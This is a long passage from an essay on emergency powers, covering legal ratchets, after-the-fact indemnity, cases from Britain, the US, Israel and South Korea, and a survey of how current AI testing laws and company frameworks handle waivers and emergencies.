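In American law, declared emergencies are easier to start than to end. A president can declare one alone, but Congress can end it only by a resolution that the president may veto, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. This is a ratchet, although a weak one, because a new president can end the emergency. President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office. In April 2023 he signed a resolution of Congress ending the Covid-19 emergency, which had lasted three years.

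In the 2008 History News Network post *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, the theory's best-known defender says that the ratchet has worked fully in the United States only since the Progressive Era, when the right ideological conditions first existed. This is a narrower claim than critics sometimes suggest. He also complains that economists dismissed emergencies as outliers, either removing them from long data series or treating them as brief departures from a trend. The complaint is fair, because an economist who removes the war years before measuring the growth of government has assumed that wars have no lasting effect on it.

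In a later exchange with Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) come close to conceding that emergencies have lasting effects. They accept in *Emergencies and Political Change* that a crisis widens what is politically possible, and argue that the results are often good. The Civil War led to the emancipation of the slaves, and the Depression to social security. Governments frequently extend the vote during or after wars, because it is hard to deny it to soldiers who fought for the country. Judges who block emergency measures may therefore block valuable reforms too.

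This is a good argument against treating every lasting change as a loss. But it also undermines the assumption of separation, even if the changes are improvements. The benefits Posner and Vermeule list mostly came from statutes and constitutional amendments that legislators debated and passed as permanent law, as they did with the abolition of slavery in 1865.

### Have American wars become milder?

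*War Stories* (2006), an essay in The American Interest, compares the war on terror with earlier wars and lends some support to Chief Justice Rehnquist's optimism about liberty in wartime. In the Second World War the government locked up more than 120,000 Japanese Americans, most of them for over two years. After September 11 it detained fewer than 5,000 people, all of them foreigners, and according to the essay released them within weeks. Lincoln used the army to shut down a newspaper, the government imposed comprehensive censorship in the First World War, and prosecutors charged Communist Party leaders with conspiracy early in the Cold War. By contrast, according to the essay, critics of President Bush complained mostly about his rhetoric.

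The essay suggests that the improvement happened because people learn from past abuses and hold the next government to a higher standard. During the Second World War, even J. Edgar Hoover warned against repeating the excesses of the First. If so, this is the opposite of Gross's growing dose, because the memory of a harsh measure makes the next government more cautious.

The comparison is less favourable if it includes people held abroad. The essay treats the roughly 500 detainees at Guantánamo separately because the naval base is not technically American soil. Gross would call this one of the false separations, like the belief that a rule made for Northern Ireland would apply only there. The essay also acknowledges that Padilla spent years in military detention without charge.

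Emergency measures can also become milder while lasting longer, so Rehnquist may be right about their harshness and Gross about their duration. Japanese Americans lost far more during the Second World War than anyone detained in the United States after September 11, but the government closed the last camp in 1946. The emergency declared in 2001 is still in effect more than two decades later.

### Evidence from many countries

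Scholars tend to write about Israel, Northern Ireland and the United States because emergency powers lasted so long there. A fair test of whether emergency powers end when the emergency does needs a wider sample, chosen without regard to how long the powers lasted.

About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared these provisions around the world and scored how much each favours the executive, based on factors such as who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and which powers follow. In a study of natural disasters, they found that disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages. They had not expected this, and suggested that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for increasing their power. The finding is only a correlation, and countries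 with strong executives may differ in other ways that affect death tolls. But it counts against the simple argument that more power means a better response.

Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed more than a hundred countries for "The Bound Executive" and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often restrained the national executive during Covid-19. Some courts insisted on proper procedure, and others examined whether restrictions were proportionate. This is strong evidence against the view that nobody can restrain an executive in an emergency, and it fits Loevy's picture of many institutions arguing over what the government may do.

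A pandemic may be an unusually easy case, though. Judges could read the same infection figures as ministers, and almost everyone felt the restrictions, so a government that went too far had plenty of critics. When a government acts on a secret intelligence report about a small group of suspects, judges can't see the same evidence and few people feel the restrictions. The survey also mainly covers control during an emergency. A government that consults its parliament properly may still keep the powers afterwards, and measuring that would mean following individual measures for years.

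### The tariff ruling of 2026

The most important recent case of a court rejecting a claimed emergency power is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. He then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from almost every country and, for a time, 145 percent on most Chinese goods. On February 20, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

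The government relied on two words in the statute, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that these words were not enough to authorize tariffs. The act never mentions tariffs, and in almost fifty years no other president had used it to impose them. Gross describes this kind of growth, in which an old emergency power is put to a new use, but here judges reversed it within about a year.

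Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to authorize clearly any transfer of a power of vast economic or political significance. He wrote that emergency statutes are no exception, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The majority that ruled against the tariffs therefore did not agree on how sceptically courts should read emergency laws in general.

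By August the government had refunded importers about $100 billion because of the ruling, according to KABC's *$100B Returned to Importers Following Tariff Court Ruling* (2026), which cites NBC News. But importers had kept paying during the lawsuit because the lower courts' rulings against the tariffs were on hold. The administration also imposed replacement tariffs under another trade law within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Justice Kavanaugh had predicted in his dissent that other statutes might justify most of the tariffs, with a few more procedural steps.

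The Court did not decide whether a trade deficit that has lasted for decades is an emergency, or when such an emergency would end. It limited what a president can do after declaring an emergency but left the power to declare one almost unchanged. Six months later, Trump used the same act to declare an emergency over the electricity grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

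Congress could go further than the Court. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urged Congress in November to take the opportunity to start limiting these powers. The simplest change would be to let an emergency lapse unless Congress votes to continue it. Ackerman's plan starts from the same rule, then requires increasingly large majorities to keep renewing the emergency.

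### After the first waiver

A single waiver of the four-week AI safety test should end by itself once the testers finish, but the justification officials gave for it could last much longer.

If officials decided that a trial with a few hundred engineers does not count as "use", every company could rely on that reading from then on. If they used a waiver clause and nothing went wrong, they would treat that waiver as the starting point for the next request. Officials who had skipped two of the four weeks of tests because a rival was two weeks away might skip all four weeks if a rival were already ahead. An office set up to handle urgent waivers would have staff, a budget and a reason to find urgent cases.

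A race between two states is more like Israel's emergency than like a bank closure, because nobody can say when it is over. A waiver clause that applied "for the duration of the race" would probably become the ordinary rule. A fixed expiry date is better, but the American record suggests that it does little if the person who wants the power can renew it alone. Carter's Iran emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed it every year since 1980.

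## Whether officials admit breaking the law and are judged for it

If officials break the law openly and the public then judges them, no new emergency power should remain afterwards, because nobody granted one. Gross claims this as an advantage over accommodation, but it depends on officials admitting what they did and on the public having a real chance to reject it. The cases of Jefferson, Captain Little and Lincoln show that something like this can happen, but all three date from before 1865, and only Jefferson's purchase of munitions fits the model well. More recent cases are less encouraging.

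### Indemnity after the First World War

Gross sees an indemnity act as a chance for legislators, who tend to avoid responsibility during a crisis, to review the government's actions after the pressure has eased. The US Supreme Court remarked in 1884 that all governments pass such acts when the occasion requires it. Britain passed a very broad one in 1920.

During the First World War, British officials ran much of the country by regulations under the Defence of the Realm Act. In May 1916 they took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house Royal Flying Corps headquarters staff. According to the case summary on LawNet, a legal database, the owners gave up the building under protest, and the government denied that they had a legal right to compensation. The House of Lords ruled for the owners on May 10, 1920, in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (The Law Reports).

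Parliament passed the Indemnity Act three months later. The Act barred lawsuits and prosecutions over most of what officials had done in good faith during the war. In Hansard's *Indemnity Bill*, part of the official record of parliamentary debates, the government's speaker said such bills were "not uncommon after a war", but this one had to cover more than usual because the war had spread over so wide an area. The bill also validated acts of courts and regulations in various parts of the world.

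Gross wants ratification to be explicit and particular, and this ratification was only explicit. Ministers did not have to list the illegal acts or admit to any of them, so Parliament forgave officials for acts it had never heard about.

A speaker in Hansard (1920) assured the Lords that, under the act, people who had already won in court against the Crown would keep what they had won. The act was broad, but a speaker in Hansard's *War Charges Validity No 2 Bill* recalled that "ingenious lawyers" had found illegal actions it did not cover. The best known was a charge of twopence a gallon that dairies had to pay for permission to buy milk. The courts held that this was a tax Parliament had never approved.

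By 1924 Lord Parmoor, one of the judges in the hotel case, was a government minister, and he asked the Lords to make such charges valid retroactively. According to Hansard, he said the charges had failed because they lacked Parliament's sanction, not on moral grounds. The same year, as Hansard (1924) records, an MP raised a judge's regret that the government should keep "money illegally obtained", but the minister responsible declined to act. Parliament's approval protected the Treasury at the expense of the people who had paid, whereas the owners of the Danish ship kept their damages when Congress forgave Captain Little.

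A smaller British case comes closer to what Gross wants. In March 1923 the home secretary had about a hundred people arrested in Britain and sent to Dublin, where the new Irish Free State interned them. In May the Court of Appeal ruled that one of these orders was unlawful. Within weeks Parliament passed the *Restoration of Order in Ireland (Indemnity) Act 1923*, which barred civil and criminal proceedings over such orders. This time Parliament knew what it was forgiving and decided quickly. But the home secretary had defended the orders as lawful until he lost in court, rather than admitting that he had broken the law.

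### American surveillance without warrants

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to monitor some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a warrant from a special court and made illegal surveillance punishable by up to five years in prison. The act already let the attorney general approve an urgent wiretap and apply to the court afterwards, and it let the president dispense with warrants for fifteen days after Congress declared war.

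Government lawyers argued in secret opinions that the president's powers as commander in chief made the programme lawful. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders concluded that part of the programme had no adequate legal basis and refused to certify the programme. Bush renewed it anyway and changed it only after several senior officials prepared to resign.

*The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush confirmed the report the next day but said the surveillance was lawful. The Justice Department then published a 42-page defence, in which it also argued that Congress had implicitly approved the programme when it authorized force against those responsible for September 11.

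Bush had won re-election in November 2004, but under Gross's model the vote could not count as ratification of the surveillance, because voters did not know about it. If the newspaper had published the story before the election, the vote might have counted.

A federal judge in Detroit ruled in 2006 that the programme was unconstitutional, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year. The list of targets was secret, so the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, and the court would not hear the case without that proof. An official who keeps the details of a breach secret may therefore avoid judgment even after the public learns of it.

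Customers had also sued the telephone companies that helped the NSA. In July 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified that a company had been assured in writing that the surveillance was lawful and authorized by the president. The same act gave the government new legal authority for much of such surveillance. Congress voted openly after a long public argument, so this was a form of ratification. But the act came almost seven years after the programme began, and it mainly protected companies. No official was prosecuted for the surveillance.

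Congress also ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the programme. Their unclassified report appeared a year after Congress granted the immunity. Most of the intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name specific cases in which the programme had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success. A legislature judging whether an illegal act was necessary would presumably want to know this before it voted.

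The programme is hard to place among the three models. Its legal argument fits accommodation, because Bush claimed an inherent power. But officials acting under accommodation would let a court test their reading of the law, and this government told only a few legislators and judges about it. Until 2005 the programme was closer to a concealed breach of the law, supported by a legal opinion.

### Israel after the 1999 ruling

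Israel came closer to Gross's model in a different way. In September 1999 its Supreme Court ruled that Shin Bet interrogators had no authority to shake suspects, tie them in painful positions or deprive them of sleep to break them. In a passage that Gross quotes, the court's president admitted that the fear of preventing the country from dealing properly with terrorists "troubles us", but he wrote that judges, who demand that others obey the law, must demand the same of themselves.

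The Landau Commission had used the defence of necessity to justify force in advance, but the court held that the defence could only apply afterwards. An interrogator who used force to stop an imminent explosion might face trial, plead necessity and be acquitted. But the state could not base general rules about force on the defence, because it concerns one person's improvised response to an unforeseen event. If the Knesset wanted interrogators to have this power, it would have to pass a law.

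An interrogator in this position acts without authority and cannot be sure of escaping punishment, much as Gross recommends. Unlike in Gross's model, though, someone who pleads necessity asks the law for an excuse, and a court rather than the public decides whether to grant it. The uncertainty should still discourage interrogators from acting without authority.

The uncertainty did not last long, because the court had said that the attorney general could set out when interrogators would not stand trial, and the attorney general issued guidelines the next month. Prosecutors would consider how serious and imminent the danger was, whether there were other ways to prevent it, and which level of the Shin Bet had authorized the act. An interrogator who wanted protection therefore had good reason to ask a superior first, and the superior's agreement came very close to the permission that the court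 had refused.

The Shin Bet also adopted internal rules on which senior officials interrogators should consult. In December 2017 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by a prisoner, Assad Abu Ghosh, and held that rules of this kind did not conflict with the 1999 ruling. Formally, each interrogator still made an individual decision and took a personal risk, but in practice there was now a procedure for making that decision.

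Interrogators who followed the procedure also had little reason to fear a trial. Shin Bet interrogators faced more than a thousand complaints between 2001 and 2021, and none had led to an indictment, according to the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case. For more than a decade after the ruling, the official who first examined the complaints was a Shin Bet employee.

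The ruling probably did some good. Human rights groups had described force as routine before 1999, and it seems to have become much rarer afterwards. But this may be because the court banned particular methods, as a defender of business as usual would recommend, rather than because interrogators feared a trial.

### South Korea's martial law

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. Soldiers and police tried to keep the members out, but 190 of the 300 got in, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and all 190 voted to end martial law. The vote came within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's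 *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none, which also ended his immunity from prosecution on other charges (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). On February 19, 2026, a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) lists this case among ten criminal cases against him.

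Former president Yoon Suk Yeol never admitted breaking the law. The journalist Yoon Min-sik (2026) reports in *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* that at the final appeal hearing in November, the former president still claimed to have acted within his constitutional rights, saying he had wanted to "notify and awaken the public" because the opposition had paralysed the government. The Constitutional Court had already ruled that a wish to warn the public is not a legitimate ground for martial law.

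Yoon announced martial law publicly, but he concealed other acts. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against him. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he had denied Cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsified the proclamation to cover this up and later destroyed the document. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court reduced his sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), he aimed to provoke an attack that would give him a pretext for martial law. This is close to the invented emergency that Tsai warns about.

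Yet Yoon seems to have cared about looking lawful. When another court acquitted him of perjury, it thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026)). If he had thought that no law applied, he would hardly have bothered with a Cabinet meeting or a forged document.

Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the district court refused to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection, because that could deter a president from using the army against a real threat. The crime was using force to stop the Assembly from working. A president who honestly misjudges a danger may therefore lose office but is unlikely to go to prison for life. That range of consequences seems sensible, and it resembles a pattern that Schauer,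 whom Gross cites, found in the United States. Officials who break the law usually face light consequences if they turn out to be right, but suffer more than they would for bad policy alone if they turn out to be wrong.

The court also punished subordinates. It sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years in prison and the national police chief to 12, but acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that they shared the plan to subvert the constitution. Anyone who receives such an order in future has a strong reason to question it.

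Hundreds of Yoon's supporters protested against the verdict, and the leader of his party accused the new government of controlling the judges. Gross writes of "the people" ratifying or rejecting an illegal act, but a divided country may not agree on who has the right to decide for it.

### Why officials claim to have acted lawfully

The same pattern appears in all four countries:

| Case | Breach admitted? | Legal basis claimed | Who judged, and when | Result |
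|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, First World War | Not in particular | Wartime regulations and the Crown's inherent powers | Parliament, 21 months after the fighting ended | Broad immunity |
| US surveillance from 2001 | No | President's inherent powers, and the 2001 vote to authorize force | Congress, after almost seven years | Immunity for companies, no prosecutions of officials |
| Israeli interrogations after 1999 | Force sometimes, illegality no | Necessity | Complaints inspector and attorney general, case by case | No indictments by 2021 |
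| South Korea, 2024 | No | Constitutional power to declare martial law | Assembly within hours, Constitutional Court in four months, trial court in 14 | Removal, and a life sentence under appeal |

Four cases are a small sample, and all of them are famous. An official who admits a minor breach and quickly wins approval may leave little record, so open lawbreaking could be somewhat more common than the table suggests. But if officials often behaved as Gross recommends, a modern example should be easier to find.

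In a footnote, Gross gives two reasons for the pattern besides its convenience for presidents. Citizens find it hard to accept that a brave official might have to break the law to save them. Congress has also passed so many emergency statutes that a president can almost always find one to cite.

Officials also have a simpler reason not to admit breaking the law. Claiming to have acted lawfully carries very little risk, since a court may accept the claim, and if it doesn't, the official can still plead good faith. Admitting to a crime, by contrast, gives prosecutors evidence to use against the official. The Korean court did count Yoon's failure to apologize against him, but a slightly shorter sentence is a weak incentive for an official who expects to avoid conviction.

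Much of what looks like extra-legal action is therefore accommodation if officials disclose the facts and let someone test their reading of the law, and concealed breach if they do not. The British hotel case was accommodation that failed in court. The American programme combined accommodation and concealed breach for four years.

Gross's model sets out how officials ought to act, and Gross never claimed that they usually act this way. Even in the shopping mall example, Gross expects the police to act differently. So the cases do not refute the model, just as widespread lying would not refute the view that people should be honest.

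This is a fair answer, but it leaves Gross's model open to the objection Gross raises against business as usual, that governments will not obey it in a crisis. Governments rarely observe a duty of candour either. Gross also thinks that the duty forces citizens to take responsibility, since they can no longer say that they did not know. But if officials keep quiet, citizens never have to take that responsibility. A country that wants to use Gross's model will need other ways to get the facts out, such as inspectors with access to secret files and protection for subordinates who report a breach.

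### Four conditions for judging officials afterwards

Whatever officials say about the law, judgment afterwards can restrain them only if four conditions hold.

1. **The public knows.** People need to know what happened and enough of the reasons to assess it. Americans voted in 2004 without knowing about the surveillance, and the British Parliament forgave acts that nobody had listed.
2. **Someone is answerable.** A particular person has to face a penalty if approval does not come. A blanket indemnity removes the penalty for everyone at once, and an official who can point to a superior's approval may escape it too.
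3. **The judges are independent.** This applies to legislators and prosecutors as well as courts. A Shin Bet employee was badly placed to judge Shin Bet interrogators, while the Korean members who voted against their own party's president showed real independence.
4. **There is still time and power to respond.** The institutions that judge the act have to survive it, and their decision has to be able to change something.

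South Korea met all four, but the last one only narrowly. The Assembly needed 151 votes to order Yoon to lift martial law. If the soldiers had kept out another 40 members, it could not have done so that night, and the later trials might never have taken place.

These conditions can be met without a confession. Yoon confessed to nothing, but the country still judged him because he had acted on live television. Admissions are most valuable when officials act in secret, which is also when officials have the least reason to make them.

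### A letter from the attorney general

In the four-week case, the American surveillance programme suggests that officials would be less likely to make an open announcement than to tell the company privately that a limited trial of the AI model does not count as "use" under the statute. The attorney general would put this in a letter, and the company would start using the model in the second week. If the public found out years later, the company would show the letter and ask the legislature for immunity.

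By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times, and a judgment on the skipped tests would have little practical effect. The statute could make this harder by requiring the company to tell the testing agency and an opposition-led committee on the day it starts using an untested model for any purpose, whatever its lawyers call that use. It could also rule out secret legal opinions as a defence, and name one official who must sign the decision and answer for it.

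The testers should not work for the company or for the security service that wants the model. The committee also needs the power to order the company to switch the model off while that is still possible, so it may have to meet within hours, as the Korean Assembly did.

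## What present rules on AI testing say about emergencies

The United States has no law like the hypothetical statute requiring four weeks of tests. No federal statute requires a company to test an AI model before releasing it or using it internally. Three states have passed laws on the most powerful models, but these mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety rules.

All three models presuppose a binding rule. If no law requires a test, a company that skips it has not broken the law, and nobody has had to make an exception for it. This differs from business as usual, under which the law still requires the company to finish the tests in an emergency. The two are easy to confuse because neither involves an emergency power, but without a rule the company can skip the tests whether or not there is an emergency.

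The absence of a rule also differs from the case Acheson described, in which law stops applying because a state's survival is at stake. Here legislators never wrote the law. Officials therefore have no violation to confess or ask the public to ratify, and anyone who objects to the skipped test has to ask for new legislation.

Whether skipping a test is a breach depends on whether a rule requires the test, whether that rule binds the company or agency that skipped it, and whether it has an exception for emergencies.

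### California, New York and Illinois

The earliest of the three state laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

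SB 53 lets each company choose its own risk assessments and does not prescribe a particular test, a minimum length of testing or a passing score. The company's framework must cover how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of the assessments and their results.

California law makes a large developer's published framework enforceable, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework promises four weeks of tests breaks the law if it stops after two, but a competitor that never made that promise can stop after two weeks without breaking it.

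SB 53 has no emergency exception, so it appears to follow the business-as-usual model. But a company in a hurry may not need an exception, because it can amend its framework at any time and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In the four-week case, the company could cut the promised testing to two weeks, start using the AI model, and publish the change and its justification after the original four weeks had ended. A prosecutor might argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes a new one, and the law's wording does not clearly settle this.

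National security officials could also avoid SB 53 by contract, because the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and the developer. They could sign one that obliges the company to put the model to use in the second week, without having to declare an emergency, ask a legislature or set an end date. This exception has none of the limits that a good waiver clause would have, though it is reasonable for a state not to obstruct national defence, and federal law might prevail anyway.

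Outsiders would also find it hard to discover that a company had skipped tests before internal use. The public report is due only when the company makes a model available to others. For internal use, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

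SB 53 is stronger against concealed breaches. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, so recording unfinished tests as complete would be a separate violation. Employees who assess or manage the relevant risks may report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. That would do little to deter a company that expected to gain much from the model.

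New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its owners but does not cover testing. The act exempts academic research at universities and a state research consortium, but it has no exception for emergencies.

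New York's original act came closer to a release gate. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and that the amended version closely tracks California's law. The original would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text from the New York State Senate also required the company's safety protocol to cover whether the model could evade human control, and to be specific enough for an outsider to check that the company had followed it.

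Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, the law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor must report and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements, including the reasons for it, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill has no emergency exception either. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had skipped a promised test, but perhaps not until a year later, when the company would probably be using a newer model.

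### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains both a detailed emergency exception and a large area with no rule at all.

Before a company puts a "high-risk" AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, on the market, the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. The company often does this check itself. Article 46 lets a national authority authorize a particular system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authorization lasts for a limited time while the assessment continues, and the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

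This is a careful form of accommodation, with most of what the four-week statute's waiver clause would need. The authorization covers one system, someone other than the company grants it, and the tests continue. The safety requirements also still apply, since the authority may grant the authorization only if it concludes that the system meets them.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system without authorization, provided they request it during the use or soon after. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This resembles Gross's extra-legal measures model, since officials act first and cannot be sure of approval. But the act permits this, so they have no lawbreaking to admit, and the regulator, not the public, judges them.

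Article 46 would do little to help the company in the four-week case, because it applies to high-risk uses, not to the training of a powerful general model. The act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It has no equivalent of Article 46 to relieve developers of this duty in an emergency.

The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army can therefore put such a system into service without the act's tests and without an exemption under Article 46, though other laws may still restrict it. The exclusion also applies in peacetime, so it is not an emergency power, but it means the act does not cover the setting where officials are most likely to plead an emergency.

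### Waivers for the US government's own AI

Rules for the American government's own use of AI are more explicit about exceptions. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the department begins formal development and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

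The part that nobody may waive resembles the human rights that no emergency can suspend, but it protects a procedure. A weakness of the rule is that the deputy secretary, who decides on waivers, belongs to the department that wants the weapon. A Roman consul, by contrast, could not appoint himself dictator. The phrase "urgent military need" is also vague enough to cover a race with a rival as well as an attack.

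Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, issued in April 2025. An agency must test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing for a specific use after finding that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

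The first ground would be useful in the four-week statute because it covers cases where a test would reduce safety more than improve it. The second is much looser, since almost any delay impedes something. Agencies must track their waivers and report them to the budget office, which gives someone outside the agency a chance to object.

Neither document binds a private company that wants to release a model. M-25-21 also excludes national security systems, so it would not cover a model that intelligence officials wanted for their own use.

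### When a rival releases first

Some AI companies have policies for what to do if a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

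Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, which also applied if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. If Anthropic used the clause, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that relies less on fixed promises to stop, partly because a pause by one careful company might leave AI development to less careful ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer, and the company's adoption of the safety measures in it depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

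There is a sensible argument for such clauses, since one company does little good by withholding a dangerous capability that is already available elsewhere. But if every company relies on this argument, each can point to another's lower standards to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival slows that decline but doesn't prevent it.

The clauses would help the company in the four-week case less than its managers might hope. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival has already released a model, but the officials have only a forecast that a rival will be ahead in two weeks. The clause is also about lowering safeguards, the protections a company adds after it knows what a model can do, and not about skipping the tests that would show which safeguards are necessary.

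These policies are not law, so they are only analogous to accommodation. SB 53 brings them closer to it, because a company that loosens its safeguards under a clause in its published framework is still complying with the framework, and therefore with California law. Without such a clause, the company would have to amend the framework or break the law. OpenAI's clause also requires the company to announce that it is loosening its safeguards. Gross would welcome the announcement, though he would demand it of an official who had broken a rule, and a company using the clause is following one.

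It can be hard to tell whether a company broke a rule or no rule applied. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. If OpenAI's framework promised those checks, skipping them might violate SB 53. If not, OpenAI may have been reckless without breaching that part of the law.

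### The Defense Production Act and test results

An emergency can be a reason to relax a check, but governments can also use emergency powers to impose one, as the United States has tried to do with AI.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government make industry produce what the military needed. The order set no standard that a model had to pass, and a company that reported bad results could still release the model.

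Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden exceeded the act because its main purpose is to secure supplies of goods, while his order was largely about possible future harms from AI. Mehra acknowledges that the act's text plausibly supports Biden. It lets the president obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, and its definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids.

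Mehra's history of the act illustrates the growth that Gross describes. President Ford used the act to speed up the Alaska oil pipeline, and President Trump used it during the pandemic to obtain ventilators. Trump also used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and President Biden used it to increase supplies of baby formula. Mehra thinks the last two uses went too far. Congress chose some of this growth by widening the definition of national defence several times.

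The reporting duty was an emergency measure that ended in 2025, when Trump rescinded Biden's order. It ended because a new president disliked it, and nobody had shown that the danger had passed.

By May 2026 Trump's administration was considering its own review of new models. Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the president probably could not require such a review. They considered the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and thought courts would be unlikely to accept any of them as a legal basis. They recommended a voluntary test period of two or three weeks instead, and expected companies to agree because none would want to be blamed for a cyberattack after bypassing the government's tests.

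### June 2026: a voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration at first made testing voluntary. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that it can check them for dangers such as hacking. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and the administration has emphasized that taking part is voluntary.

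On paper, then, a company that released a model without the review would break no law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticizes the order for this, arguing that it provides much of the structure good regulation would need but does not make it compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, worries instead that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and the courts. A statute could meet both objections by making the review compulsory and letting companies appeal to a judge.

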